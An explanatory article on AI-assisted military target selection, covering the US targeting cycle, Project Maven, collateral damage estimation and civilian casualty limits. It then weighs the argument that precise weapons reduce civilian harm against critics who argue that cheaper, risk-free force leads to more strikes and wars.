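# AI-Assisted Target Selection and the Argument That Precision Can Increase the Scale of Violence

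## How armed forces choose targets and what AI changes

Targeting means deciding what to attack, with which weapon and in what order. A target may be a person, a vehicle, a building or equipment such as a radar. For decades analysts and staff officers did nearly all of this by eye and by hand, so the number of trained people at a headquarters limited how many targets it could prepare. Since 2017 the United States has moved parts of the job to software that learns from data, and other countries, including Israel and Ukraine, have done the same.

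In AI-assisted target selection, AI software finds, ranks or proposes people, buildings or vehicles to strike, and a human approves the strike. Most of these programs are decision-support systems, which gather data and offer recommendations to a commander who formally decides. Autonomous weapons differ in that they pick and attack a target with no further human approval.

Armed forces say that AI-assisted target selection makes strikes more precise. Critics answer that it also makes strikes cheaper and quicker to prepare, so commanders will order more of them. Whether it lowers or raises the total harm to people under attack depends on the harm each strike does, the number of strikes, and how far commanders' rules and intentions govern both.

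### From sensor to strike

The United States has published its method for choosing targets in unusual detail. In *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, describe a cycle that begins with a commander's objectives and ends with a check on results. Staff plan most strikes in advance. When a target appears without warning, they go through the cycle faster, usually within the current 24-hour period.

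The cycle first needs data, such as drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted calls and documents. Armed forces have long collected more of it than they could review. The think tank CSIS, in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, cites an executive of the satellite company Maxar who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's main targeting-software project, recalled that staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Software now does much of the gathering and first review, including translation. People still decide what they need to know and where to point the sensors.

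Next, the data must be interpreted. Image-recognition software draws a box around a possible target in a video feed, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Identifying people as targets relies on less direct evidence. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, Airwars tells a fictional story based on technology now in use. An army's software scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy force, and classes anyone who scores seven or above as a member. One man scores seven because of his contacts, his movements and some machine-translated posts. The analyst, who has three minutes and does not speak the dialect, skips part of the evidence and confirms the classification. Airwars wrote the story as a warning, but it shows where mistakes can enter the process. The last of these points is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough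 checking.

Under the US procedure, once a sighting is confirmed, staff open an electronic folder on the possible target and record its location, its function and the reason for attacking it. Intelligence agencies may vet the folder. A board then checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, a military's own orders on when, how and against whom its forces may use force. Targets that pass go onto a list, and commanders nominate targets from it for a given period. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because the intelligence agencies lack the capacity. They also note that a draft list can hold more targets than the force can hit, in which case staff draw a cut-off line across it. A stored list of targets ready for attack is often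 called a target bank.

Software is now used at this stage too. In a public demonstration in March 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, turned an object on a screen into a detection with three mouse clicks and moved it into the approval workflow, as DefenseScoop reported in *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Other programs propose the targets themselves, as Israel's Gospel and Lavender have done in Gaza. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats programs that process intelligence separately from programs that nominate targets, because a criticism of one kind does not always apply to another. An analyst must still interpret a program's count of trucks in a photograph, whereas the nomination of a building already includes an interpretation.

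Before a strike, trained analysts estimate how many civilians it may harm, using software that automates much of the procedure. A commander then weighs the options. The US system compares available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and ranks them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI can cut steps that took hours or days to seconds, as quoted by the Georgetown research centre CSET. An operator can send the order through the same software, and a crew or a remote pilot carries it out. Analysts then study new images of the site to judge the damage, and the software stores their findings.

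### Three meanings of precision

People use the word "precision" for three properties of a strike, and a strike can have one without the others.

Weapon accuracy is how close a weapon lands to the point it was aimed at. US planners express it as the radius of a circle in which 90 percent of weapons should land. The coordinates of the target carry an error of their own, and planners combine the two:

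total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

As an invented example, suppose the delivery error is 5 metres and the location error is 12 metres. The combined error is 13 metres, and eliminating the delivery error would reduce it only to 12. Guidance kits produced much of the gain in weapon accuracy, well before the present software. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) reports that precision munitions made up 8 percent of US fires in the 1991 Gulf War and 68 percent in the 2003 Iraq war.

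Precision can mean correct target identification, where the target is what the attacker believes it is. It can also mean the care an attacker takes to limit harm around the target, for example by choosing a smaller warhead or striking when the street is empty.

A missile can fly through exactly the window its crew chose and still hit the wrong target if the building was misidentified. For example, headquarters may believe that a school is still the arms store it was years ago. Planners can spare the houses next door by choosing a small warhead and a suitable direction of attack, but these precautions do not protect the children in the school. Something similar may have happened at Minab in Iran on 28 February 2026. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece, an initial US inquiry found American forces probably responsible for a strike on a girls' school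 beside a military compound, and targeting staff appear to have relied on outdated intelligence. The Pentagon has not disclosed what part AI played.

Most collateral damage incidents seem to result from misidentified targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write this in a footnote to *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), based on reports from operations, but they give no figures. The document is the US military's own instruction to its analysts, and the military has no obvious motive to overstate the problem. If the footnote is right, the effect of AI on civilians depends much more on whether it improves identification than on further gains in bombing accuracy.

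### The legal rules

International law sets three main rules for an attack. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians, and may not fire without a specific military target. Precautions means that attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, give warning where circumstances allow, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

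Because the proportionality rule concerns expected harm, lawyers judge an attack by what the attacker knew, or should have known, beforehand. A strike may therefore be lawful even if it kills many people, or unlawful even if it kills nobody. In Just Security, a group of authors who have served in military operations call proportionality highly subjective because it compares two unlike things that are each hard to measure. They think precautions protect civilians better in practice. They also point out that rules of engagement are usually stricter than the law, and that US forces generally require "reasonable certainty" that a target is legitimate.

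### How a harm estimate works

The US method, which NATO has also approved for its operations, has five levels. The analyst first confirms that somebody has positively identified the target; if nobody has, the process stops. The analyst then draws a zone around the target, covering the area the weapon's harmful effects are likely to reach, and looks for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the method supports the strike. If there are any, the analyst moves up a level, where the zone is smaller but the strike must meet tighter conditions, such as using a guided weapon or a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground or inside the building. For the first three levels, the acceptable risk of serious wounds to a person standing unprotected in the open is below 10 percent.

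The analyst estimates the number of casualties only at the fifth level. The main inputs are population density tables and factors for each class of weapon. The analyst adjusts these inputs if surveillance shows more or fewer people than the tables predict.

The number of civilian deaths expected from a strike helps determine who may approve it. A civilian casualty limit is the number of expected deaths above which a strike is barred or needs higher approval. In an example from Just Security, an estimate of two deaths might move the decision from the targeting team to a one-star general. Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer who was a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Gersten also described waking the regional commander, General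 Lloyd Austin, to ask for a limit of 15, and said that Austin agreed every time. By this account, the limit served more to require a senior commander's approval than to cap deaths.

The Pentagon dropped the numerical limits from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman said it had found them neither effective nor useful. But according to an article in Just Security, the rank needed to approve a strike still depends on how many civilian casualties the rules of engagement tolerate, and a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still includes a casualty-estimation worksheet.

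Estimates of civilian harm deliberately exclude passers-by and cars that nobody could predict, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions. In Mosul on 17 March 2017, a US guided bomb killed the two snipers it was aimed at but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike had not known the civilians were there.

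Comparing casualty forecasts with results would show whether the method runs too high or too low, but Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting officer, told Defense Daily that the US military does not do this. A Pentagon spokesman replied that it is generally impractical to isolate the effect of one estimating tool on casualties. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed and said such statistics were both practical and necessary. Lewis has the stronger argument, because producing an unchecked number faster with software does not make it more reliable. The procedure also assumes that the target has been correctly identified, so for the school that headquarters mistook for an arms store, the analyst would have counted the neighbours but not the pupils.

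### Project Maven

Project Maven is the best-documented system of this kind. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded it on 26 April 2017 by signing a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Its first task was to apply computer vision to drone video from the war against Islamic State. The team started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. People labelled objects in stored footage, developers trained algorithms on the labels, and the algorithms picked out similar objects in new footage and alerted an analyst. According to a Department of Defense article from that year, the initial goal was to identify 38 classes of object.

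Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests by its employees, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The project has since grown beyond its first purpose, and "Maven" now names the whole programme, including the image recognition. The Maven Smart System is the software that commanders and analysts use. It shows satellite and drone images, radar, signals intelligence and the positions of friendly forces on one map. CSIS reports that the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Starting from a detection, users can get a ranked list of strike options, issue an order and see the result in the same program, which Stanley said used to take eight or nine separate systems. They can also use language models, so far Anthropic's Claude, to question documents in plain English and get suggested courses of action. The Pentagon has ordered its contractors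 to remove Claude after a dispute over terms of use.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in a series of exercises the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US history. The corps did this with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

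These figures need caution because the corps was firing at practice targets, with no enemy trying to deceive it, and Probasco does not publish the measure of performance behind the comparison. Soldiers also noticed that the algorithms did worse when the weather changed, and had to ask the developers for adjustments. DefenseScoop reports that the time between detecting a target and firing at it fell from hours to minutes or less. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS says computer vision made targeting ten times as fast, and language models then made it five times faster again. The system seems to save a great deal of labour, though the exact ratio is uncertain and none of these figures measures how often the target was the right one.

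By early 2026 every US regional command was using the Maven software, Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and the software supported the air war on Iran that began that February. On 9 March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a "program of record" by the end of September, which means it would have its own budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, as DefenseScoop explained in *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The ceiling on Palantir's contract had already risen from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that permanent status could in theory turn the software from a source of targets for humans to review into a platform for running the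 strikes themselves.

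## The case that precise targeting reduces harm

Air forces have long argued that accurate weapons make war less deadly for civilians. Retired officers and historians of air power support this view with figures from past campaigns, and military lawyers point to the precautions that accurate weapons make possible. Some analysts have since extended the argument to AI, reasoning that software that can find targets could also find nearby civilians. The figures on weapon accuracy come largely from wartime records, but most of these analysts' claims about AI are still predictions.

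### How bombs became accurate

Historians usually express accuracy as a typical miss distance, the radius of a circle around the aim point in which half the bombs land. Richard Hallion's *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare* lists what a force needed for a 90 percent chance of hitting a target of 60 by 100 feet (about 18 by 30 metres) with unguided bombs from medium altitude. The first three rows below are from Hallion, an air power historian, and the last row is for laser-guided bombs. John Correll's *The Emergence of Smart Bombs* (2010) gives their average miss in the Gulf War as 10 feet, and Hallion writes that one aircraft carrying two of them could be almost certain of a hit.

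| War | Typical miss distance | Bombs needed | Aircraft needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 3,300 feet (1 km) | 9,070 | 3,024 |
| Korea | 1,000 feet (300 m) | 1,100 | 550 |
| Vietnam, unguided bombs | 400 feet (120 m) | 176 | 44 |
| Gulf War 1991, laser-guided bombs | 10 feet (3 m) | 1 or 2 | 1 |

The number of bombs needed to hit a target is roughly proportional to the square of the typical miss distance, because stray bombs scatter over an area. Between the Korean and Vietnam wars, the typical miss distance shrank by a factor of 2.5 and the number of bombs needed fell by a factor of about 6. In a city, bombs that miss often hit homes.

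Historians disagree about the Second World War figure. Correll puts the average miss at 1,200 feet in 1943 and about 1,000 by the end of the war. Hallion also reports that in autumn 1944 only 7 percent of bombs dropped by the Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in Britain, fell within 1,000 feet of the aim point. If the bombs scattered in the usual bell-curve pattern, the typical miss was about 3,100 feet, which supports the higher figure. By either figure, guided bombs in 1991 were at least a hundred times as accurate.

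The railway bridge at Thanh Hoa in North Vietnam became the standard example. American forces made 871 flights against it up to 1972, lost 11 planes and failed to bring it down. On 13 May 1972 a small group of F-4 fighters attacked it with 26 laser-guided bombs and knocked one span off its support.

Over a whole campaign, the gain from guided weapons was real but far smaller than the table suggests. In NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, according to Hallion, forces used an average of 2.8 guided weapons for each aim point they destroyed, compared with 6.6 unguided bombs. By then, aircraft computers had also made unguided bombing much more accurate, and crews may have saved the guided weapons for harder targets.

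### What a precise strike replaces

Supporters of precise targeting accept that an accurate bomb can still kill bystanders, but they compare it with what the attacker would otherwise have done. If the alternative was area bombing, an artillery barrage or a ground assault through the same streets, the precise strike may have killed fewer people. Phillip Meilinger, a retired US Air Force pilot with a doctorate in military history, makes the strongest version of this substitution argument.

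Meilinger, in *Sanctuary from Above* (2015), starts from the historian Gil Elliot's estimate that military technology killed 46 million noncombatants in the wars of the twentieth century. Small arms killed 24 million of them and artillery and naval guns 18 million, while air attack killed fewer than 2 million. Meilinger cites an estimate that air strikes caused a quarter of civilian deaths in Vietnam. In Iraq after 2005, the share was 2.6 percent, according to the records of the project Iraq Body Count. Meilinger concludes that air power is, in the words of the former targeting officer Marc Garlasco, "probably the most discriminate weapon that exists".

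These shares are weaker evidence than they look. A weapon may account for few deaths because armies seldom used it. Iraq Body Count also records every violent civilian death, including those from insurgent bombings and sectarian murders, which were not alternatives to American air strikes.

The shares also leave out slower deaths. Meilinger quotes a journalist who admired the "artistry" with which American aircraft picked out Baghdad's power plants and telephone exchanges in 1991, and later in his article argues that blockades and sanctions kill the weakest members of a society first. A long power cut can do the same, since hospitals and water pumps need electricity. In *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*, a report for the United Nations disarmament research institute, Morais Figueiredo and Lewis (2025) want armed forces to record this indirect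 harm along with deaths and injuries.

The substitution argument depends on how often the worse alternative would have happened. Suppose soldiers come under fire from a building. Artillery would probably kill ten civilians, a guided bomb two, and a withdrawal none. The bomb saves eight lives if it replaces artillery and adds two deaths if it replaces a withdrawal. Over many such fights, the bomb reduces civilian deaths only if it replaces artillery more than one time in five.

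In *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* (2025), retired brigadier general Houston Cantwell told Air & Space Forces Magazine about flying one of two F-16s over an Afghan town in 2010 when an American convoy below came under fire from four directions. The rules permitted the pilots to drop 500-pound bombs on the buildings, but they held back because there were houses next door and the enemy fire was doing little damage. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. In this case a more precise attack replaced a cruder one, but only because the pilots chose to wait.

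Drawing on research by Human Rights Watch, Meilinger counts 35 air strikes that harmed civilians in Afghanistan in 2006 and 2007. In 33 of them, aircraft had come to help ground troops in a firefight. Staff had planned only the other two in advance. Meilinger proposes not sending ground troops at all. That would prevent these emergencies, but the proposal assumes that the war will be fought, and for some air campaigns the real alternative was to stay out of the war.

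### The number of strikes

Coalition aircraft made 5,342 strikes with major munitions in Afghanistan in those two years, so the 35 harmful ones were less than 1 percent. The count can include only incidents investigators learned of, and the percentage does not show how many people died in each.

The main objection to the case for precision is that total harm depends on the number of strikes as well as the rate of harm. If the rate had stayed the same and the coalition had struck twice as often, it would have harmed civilians about 70 times. Two supporters of precise weapons provide evidence that precision can lead to more strikes. Hallion writes that these weapons give leaders the freedom to use force closer to civilians than at any earlier time, and calls the lower risk to the attacker "another encouragement" to use them. Correll recounts that in 1972 guided bombs let the Air Force attack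 the port of Haiphong without endangering foreign ships, and a power plant without damaging the dam beside it. If commanders would otherwise have left a target alone, a precise strike on it does not replace a less precise one, so any civilian it kills is an additional death.

Supporters reply that leaders decide how often to strike, however accurate their weapons are. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who directed air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that policy had been the limiting factor there, rather than intelligence or technology. In those first months, the four-star general in charge of the region had to approve every bomb. Planners told Deptula that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days, because the rules for some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed.

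Deptula's account supports the reply, since it shows leaders limiting the number of strikes when their weapons were very accurate. But Deptula thinks the limits did harm. They led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and Deptula asks how many people died as a result, which is a form of the claim that precise force shortens wars. Deptula also welcomes software that checks for civilians near a target, and the magazine notes that such assurance could in theory cut the delays. If it did, commanders would approve more strikes, so better tools can change the number of strikes even though it remains a political choice.

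### What AI could add

Guided bombs leave the problem of misidentified targets unsolved. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, start from this gap. They work at CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, where Larry Lewis has studied civilian casualties for many years. According to CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, its analysts examined more than 2,000 incidents and found that each followed at least one of 12 paths to harm. The 2022 report looks for places along such paths where software could raise an alarm, and suggests starting with four:

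- People walking or driving into the area. Crews tend to fix their attention on the target, so image recognition would watch the surroundings and alert them.
- Changes since the damage estimate. Software would compare the images behind the estimate with the latest ones and point out, for example, extra cars beside a building.
- Mix-ups in tracking. A crew following a suspect's vehicle can lose it in traffic and pick up a civilian one, and software might notice the swap.
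- Protected symbols. Software would look for a red cross or red crescent that the crew had missed. An enemy may misuse the symbol, so a person would still have to judge what it meant.

Lewis and Ilachinski applied their proposed tools on paper to one real mistake, the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, and found that several addressed causes of the strike and might have averted it. However, they knew the outcome when they chose the tools. Software also cannot recognise a detail that the camera did not capture, and Marguiles (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that the Air Force's inspector general had concluded that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the error. The nearest thing to a test is the Australian military's field experiments on recognising protected symbols. Lewis and Ilachinski say these showed that the function is useful,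 but the experiments did not measure civilian casualties.

AI might also help planners choose smaller weapons. In *Warriors and War Algorithms* (2020), Thorne, a US Air Force officer at the Naval War College, expects better models of what each weapon will do to a target and the people around it. Planners already have ways to use such knowledge. Officers writing in Just Security describe moving the aim point away from a neighbouring house, using a building in between as a shield, and a version of the Hellfire missile that kills without an explosion. A planner who trusts a forecast that a small warhead will be enough has less reason to pick a large one. Thorne argues that soldiers have an ethical duty to minimise the harm they can foresee, so a tool that lets them foresee more helps them to act well. It would also make it harder for them to claim afterwards that they did not know.

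Palantir, the main contractor for Maven, demonstrated some of this software at a trade show in 2025. One check searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always uses the military's no-strike list, which can be out of date, and users can add other sources such as phone locations or reports from aid groups. A companion program marks possible civilians in images for an officer to confirm or reject. The customer sets the radius, the data sources and the number of checks, so the protection depends on those settings. The demonstration included no evidence that the software had reduced casualties.

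In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, written after the strike on the girls' school at Minab, the newsletter writer benvanroo imagines a hopeful use of AI, in which a language model compares an old database entry for the military compound with recent satellite pictures that show a playground and a walled schoolyard. Current models could easily do this check, but it would still require recent images and somebody with the time and authority to act on the warning. Another 2026 article, in Lawfare, blames the Pentagon's target selection process rather than AI, and argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm.

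### Measured reductions in harm

The best measured results come from Afghanistan and did not involve AI. In late 2008 the American-led coalition began to record each incident of civilian harm in a spreadsheet, with the date, place, unit and type of operation, at first to answer outside allegations. CNA's analysts then looked for patterns and found, for instance, that some air strikes called in to rescue troops continued after the danger had passed, without the approval that a planned attack would have needed. Commanders issued new orders on air strikes and checkpoints. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within the first year and kept falling, and that harm per operation also fell wherever analysts could measure it.

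CNA had helped design the changes it was assessing, and it had no comparison group, so other shifts in the war may explain part of the fall. But in January 2011, its analysts noticed that the rates were rising for several types of operation and warned headquarters. Commanders changed their procedures, and the rates fell again. This makes it more likely that the measures worked, and it supports the idea that better information protects civilians if commanders act on it. AI could gather such information faster than analysts using a spreadsheet.

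It is doubtful that any of this would carry over to a much larger war. Deptula does not expect the civilian-checking tools to be used in a war with China, which might involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, and argues that many of these would be far from civilians. A Pentagon official who spoke anonymously to the same magazine was more worried, saying that speed raises the risk to civilians and that even a small reduction in that risk would be worthwhile. The officers in Just Security also think many current precautions would be unworkable against an equally strong opponent. If they are right, the protective tools will be hardest to use in the wars with the most strikes.

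Lewis and Ilachinski call the remaining obstacle "a matter of will". They observed no military seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians, and point out that armed forces bought guided bombs to hit targets more effectively. Four years later, a former member of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence made a similar complaint in Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI* (2026), calling for no-strike lists that update themselves and models of how a strike on a power station would affect hospitals. The article puts the Pentagon's 2026 AI budget at more than $13 billion and reports no sign of money set aside for tools to protect civilians.

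## The case that cheaper force leads to more violence

Critics of precise weapons seldom deny that one guided bomb does less harm than the unguided bombs it replaces, but they argue that an attacker who can strike easily will strike more often or fight wars it would otherwise have avoided. Philosophers, lawyers and defence analysts made this argument about guided bombs and drones years before armed forces used AI to propose targets.

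### The four premises

The full argument runs as follows:

1. Precise, fast targeting lowers the cost of force to the attacker, whether in money, staff time, soldiers' lives, or political and legal trouble.
2. Governments and armed forces use more force when it costs them less.
3. The extra force does more harm than the attacker avoids by making each strike less harmful.
4. Most of the harm falls on the weaker side.

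Budgets, staff numbers and casualty records can show whether using force now involves less spending, fewer staff or fewer losses. US Army exercises in which roughly 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 suggest that it takes less staff time. But these reductions matter only if spending, staffing or the risk of losses was limiting the number of strikes. A headquarters that prepares targets ten times as fast gains little if it has no spare aircraft, or if a general must still approve every bomb.

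It is harder to show that cheaper force leads to more use of force. A rise in strikes is not enough to show this, because the enemy may have grown stronger or a new president may have been more willing to fight. Good evidence would come from comparing responses to similar threats before and after the cost fell, or from finding leaders who turned down an attack when it was costly and ordered it once it was cheap.

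Researchers can show that the extra strikes outweigh the lower harm of each one only if they have counts of strikes and civilian casualties, and an estimate of what the attacker would otherwise have done. To test the claim that the weaker side bears most of the losses, they need casualty figures for both sides, including from wars where both have precise weapons. If that claim is true, it also helps explain why the use of force would grow, because the leaders who order strikes and the voters who support them bear few of the losses.

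A reader can accept most of this argument and still reject its conclusion, because an attacker might strike more often, almost always against a weaker enemy, and still kill fewer people than it would have in a war fought with less precision. Some critics would object to the extra wars even if total deaths fell, because they think it is wrong to fight an unnecessary war.

### Acceptance and speed

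Force can become easier to use when people expect a strike to kill few soldiers and few civilians. Leaders, voters, allies or lawyers then have less reason to object, which can make a country more likely to go to war and a commander more likely to approve an attack. Software that finds targets faster can also make force easier to use, because the same staff can send more targets to the commander once the war has begun.

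Suppose analysts propose ten targets a day and the commander approves six. If the commander instead approves nine because a new bomb is more accurate, the number of strikes rises by half. If software lets the analysts propose 50 targets a day and the commander still approves 60 percent, strikes rise fivefold to 30 a day, even though the commander is no more willing to approve any given target. Stricter approval rules would counter the first increase, but they would do less about the second unless they also limited the total number of strikes or set a minimum time for each review.

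### War without risk to the attacker

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, during the war over Kosovo, without losing anyone in combat. Prospect's *Virtual war* (2000) described the citizens of NATO countries as spectators, to whom the war mattered about as much as a football game. It asked what democratic restraints on force would remain if future wars required no mobilisation or sacrifice. Carnegie Council's *Willing to Kill But Not to Die?* similarly warned that Americans might use force "more often and less carefully" if they could do so with impunity.

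The legal philosopher Paul Kahn made a different argument in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). He argues that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong as individuals, such as conscripts, because each side endangers the other, which makes killing in war something like self-defence. As Simpson (2015) summarises the argument, this justification fails when the weaker side poses no threat to the stronger. The paradox is that every army tries to protect its own soldiers, and the better it succeeds, the weaker its permission to kill becomes. Kahn concludes that riskless warfare must become a kind of policing, where shooting a particular person requires a reason beyond their membership of the other side. This would require different rules of engagement and different institutions to control the decision to use force.

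Kahn's argument is about the permission to kill, so it would hold even if riskless attacks were rare. It gives a moral reason to care that the losses fall on the weaker side, but it cannot show that attacks become more frequent. One objection is that a safe soldier may be defending someone in danger. For example, the F-16 pilots over the Afghan town in 2010 were in much less danger than the convoy below them.

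### A lower threshold for war

The claim about frequency is central to *The “New Warfare” and the New American Calculus of War* (2002), a memo Carl Conetta wrote for the Project on Defense Alternatives, a small American think tank. Conetta argued that the great wars of the twentieth century had left a general presumption that war should be rare and a last resort, and that two changes had since weakened this presumption. The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the fear that a regional war might turn nuclear. Precise weapons and better information then eased the fear of another Vietnam, because they made quick wars with few casualties seem achievable.

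Conetta's main evidence is a speech President George H. W. Bush gave at West Point in January 1993. The rule of last resort requires a government to try the alternatives before it fights. Bush avoided that language and proposed that force could be the preferred option where other approaches seemed less likely to work, which would let a government go to war without trying anything else. Conetta found the same approach in all three administrations since the Cold War, although they disagreed about much else.

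The speech is useful evidence of how leaders reasoned, but it doesn't show whether guided bombs or the Soviet collapse made intervention more common. The Soviet Union broke up in the same year that guided bombs became famous in the Gulf War, and without its main rival the United States might have intervened more often with any weapons.

Conetta also noticed that the aims of bombing grew more ambitious "in lockstep" with its precision. Planners who trusted their weapons attacked centres of government, industry and communications, which are often in cities and serve civilians too. Conetta thought this helped to explain why civilian casualties per bomb seemed to have risen again in Afghanistan. If so, an attacker may offset the gain in accuracy by choosing targets that put more civilians at risk, and the harm per strike may not fall.

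Some of the harms Conetta describes come later and do not appear in any count of strikes. After the Taliban fell, Afghanistan slid into warlordism and crime, and Conetta believed the war had also worsened the conflict between India and Pakistan over Kashmir. The memo compares a simple cost-benefit analysis of war to the market price of timber, which leaves out the cost of using up the forest.

David Cortright, a scholar of peace movements, applied the same reasoning to drones in a 2012 debate on the website Cato Unbound, arguing that anything that makes war seem easier or cheaper reduces the political inhibitions against it. In Brookings' *Drones Are a Challenge and an Opportunity*, Benjamin Wittes and Ritika Singh answered that Cortright objected to drones chiefly because they made effective force easier to use, even though they promised civilians unprecedented protection. Wittes and Singh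 thus accept that drones make force easier to use but dispute the third premise, that the extra force does more harm than good. In his *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012), Cortright argued that the more important question was whether to use force at all, which protecting civilians well during a war does not answer.

### Moral hazard and the list of enemies

Moral hazard is economists' term for taking greater risks because someone else will bear the cost, as when a fully insured driver parks carelessly. *The Moral Hazard of Drones* (2012), a New York Times essay by John Kaag and Sarah Kreps, applied the term to drone strikes. It begins with Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, murders the king and takes the throne. Gyges could kill the king at almost no risk to himself and without needing to kill bystanders, but that did not give him the right to do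 it.

Their best evidence concerns the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which limits how long an American president can keep forces in hostilities without Congress's approval. The Obama administration argued that continued air strikes did not violate it because they involved no American ground troops, no American casualties and no serious threat of any. The attackers' safety had removed a legal obstacle, as the first premise predicts. The episode is weaker support for the claim that governments then use more force, since the president might have found another justification if there had been casualties.

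Kaag and Kreps accept that drone strikes cause few casualties by historical standards and call this a good thing, but they worry that a slow, steady toll can add up without attracting attention. They also point out that "collateral damage" can mean either whatever the attacker did not intend to hit, which better weapons reduce, or harm to people who were not lawful targets, which depends on how the attacker defines a lawful target. They suggest, in a passage quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus' *As Drones Grown More Precise Their Targets Become Increasingly Vague*, that accuracy may even make officials "lax" about whom to target.

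*Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare* (2016), by the political philosopher Michael Walzer, discusses a New York Times report that the Obama administration counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant. Under that rule, a strike that kills a militant leader, three unidentified men and a child is recorded as killing one civilian, even if the three men were farmers and the true number is four. The rule makes strikes look more precise without changing who dies, and it makes the harm per strike very hard to measure. Walzer writes that estimates of the civilian share of deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan ranged from 7 to 40 percent.

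Walzer also fears that drones will lengthen the list of enemies "simply because we can get at them". His first example is Afghanistan, where American officials tried to add drug dealers to the target list on the grounds that the Taliban profited from the trade. NATO allies apparently blocked the attempt. His second example is American action against Islamist groups in West Africa that had only local ambitions.

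But Walzer also reports that strikes on groups of unidentified people whose behaviour looked suspicious seem to have fallen sharply after President Obama issued tighter rules, although drones were no more expensive than before. This counts against a simple link between cost and use. Walzer thinks drone killings can be just under tough constraints and does not want to ban them, but he asks for more people, inside and outside government, to debate and review how officials choose targets.

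### Whether humane war lasts longer

Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale, moved the argument from weapons to the conduct of war in the book *Humane* (2021). Moyn argues that after Vietnam, Americans increasingly debated how their country fought and paid less attention to whether it should be fighting, and that this helped the wars that followed the attacks of September 2001 continue without end. On this account, war met less moral and political resistance because lawyers in the command centre and few visible atrocities gave the public less to oppose.

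Moyn's forerunner is the novelist Leo Tolstoy. In *War and Peace*, Prince Andrei argues that war would be rarer if armies stopped softening it. Moyn rejects that idea and relies on Tolstoy's later writing, which identifies two risks, as a review in The New Republic explains. People who make an evil less cruel may come to tolerate it, and they may come to see their own part in it as noble because they are fighting the cruelty. *Samuel Moyn Responds* (2021), a reply to four reviewers, draws a parallel with American slavery. The historian Winthrop Jordan thought that as slavery became less brutal, people saw less reason to abolish it. Moyn admits that this is speculation.

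The historical evidence in *Humane* is mostly a sequence of events. Photographs of American guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq caused an outcry in 2004. Government lawyers then restrained the harshest interrogations, and the war went on. President Obama later relied on drones and special forces, and defended them as the course least likely to kill innocent people. This fits Moyn's account, but there are other explanations for the weaker opposition to these wars. The United States ended the draft in 1973, so most young men no longer had to fear being sent to fight. Fewer Americans also died, about 7,000 in Afghanistan and Iraq compared with about 58,000 in Vietnam.

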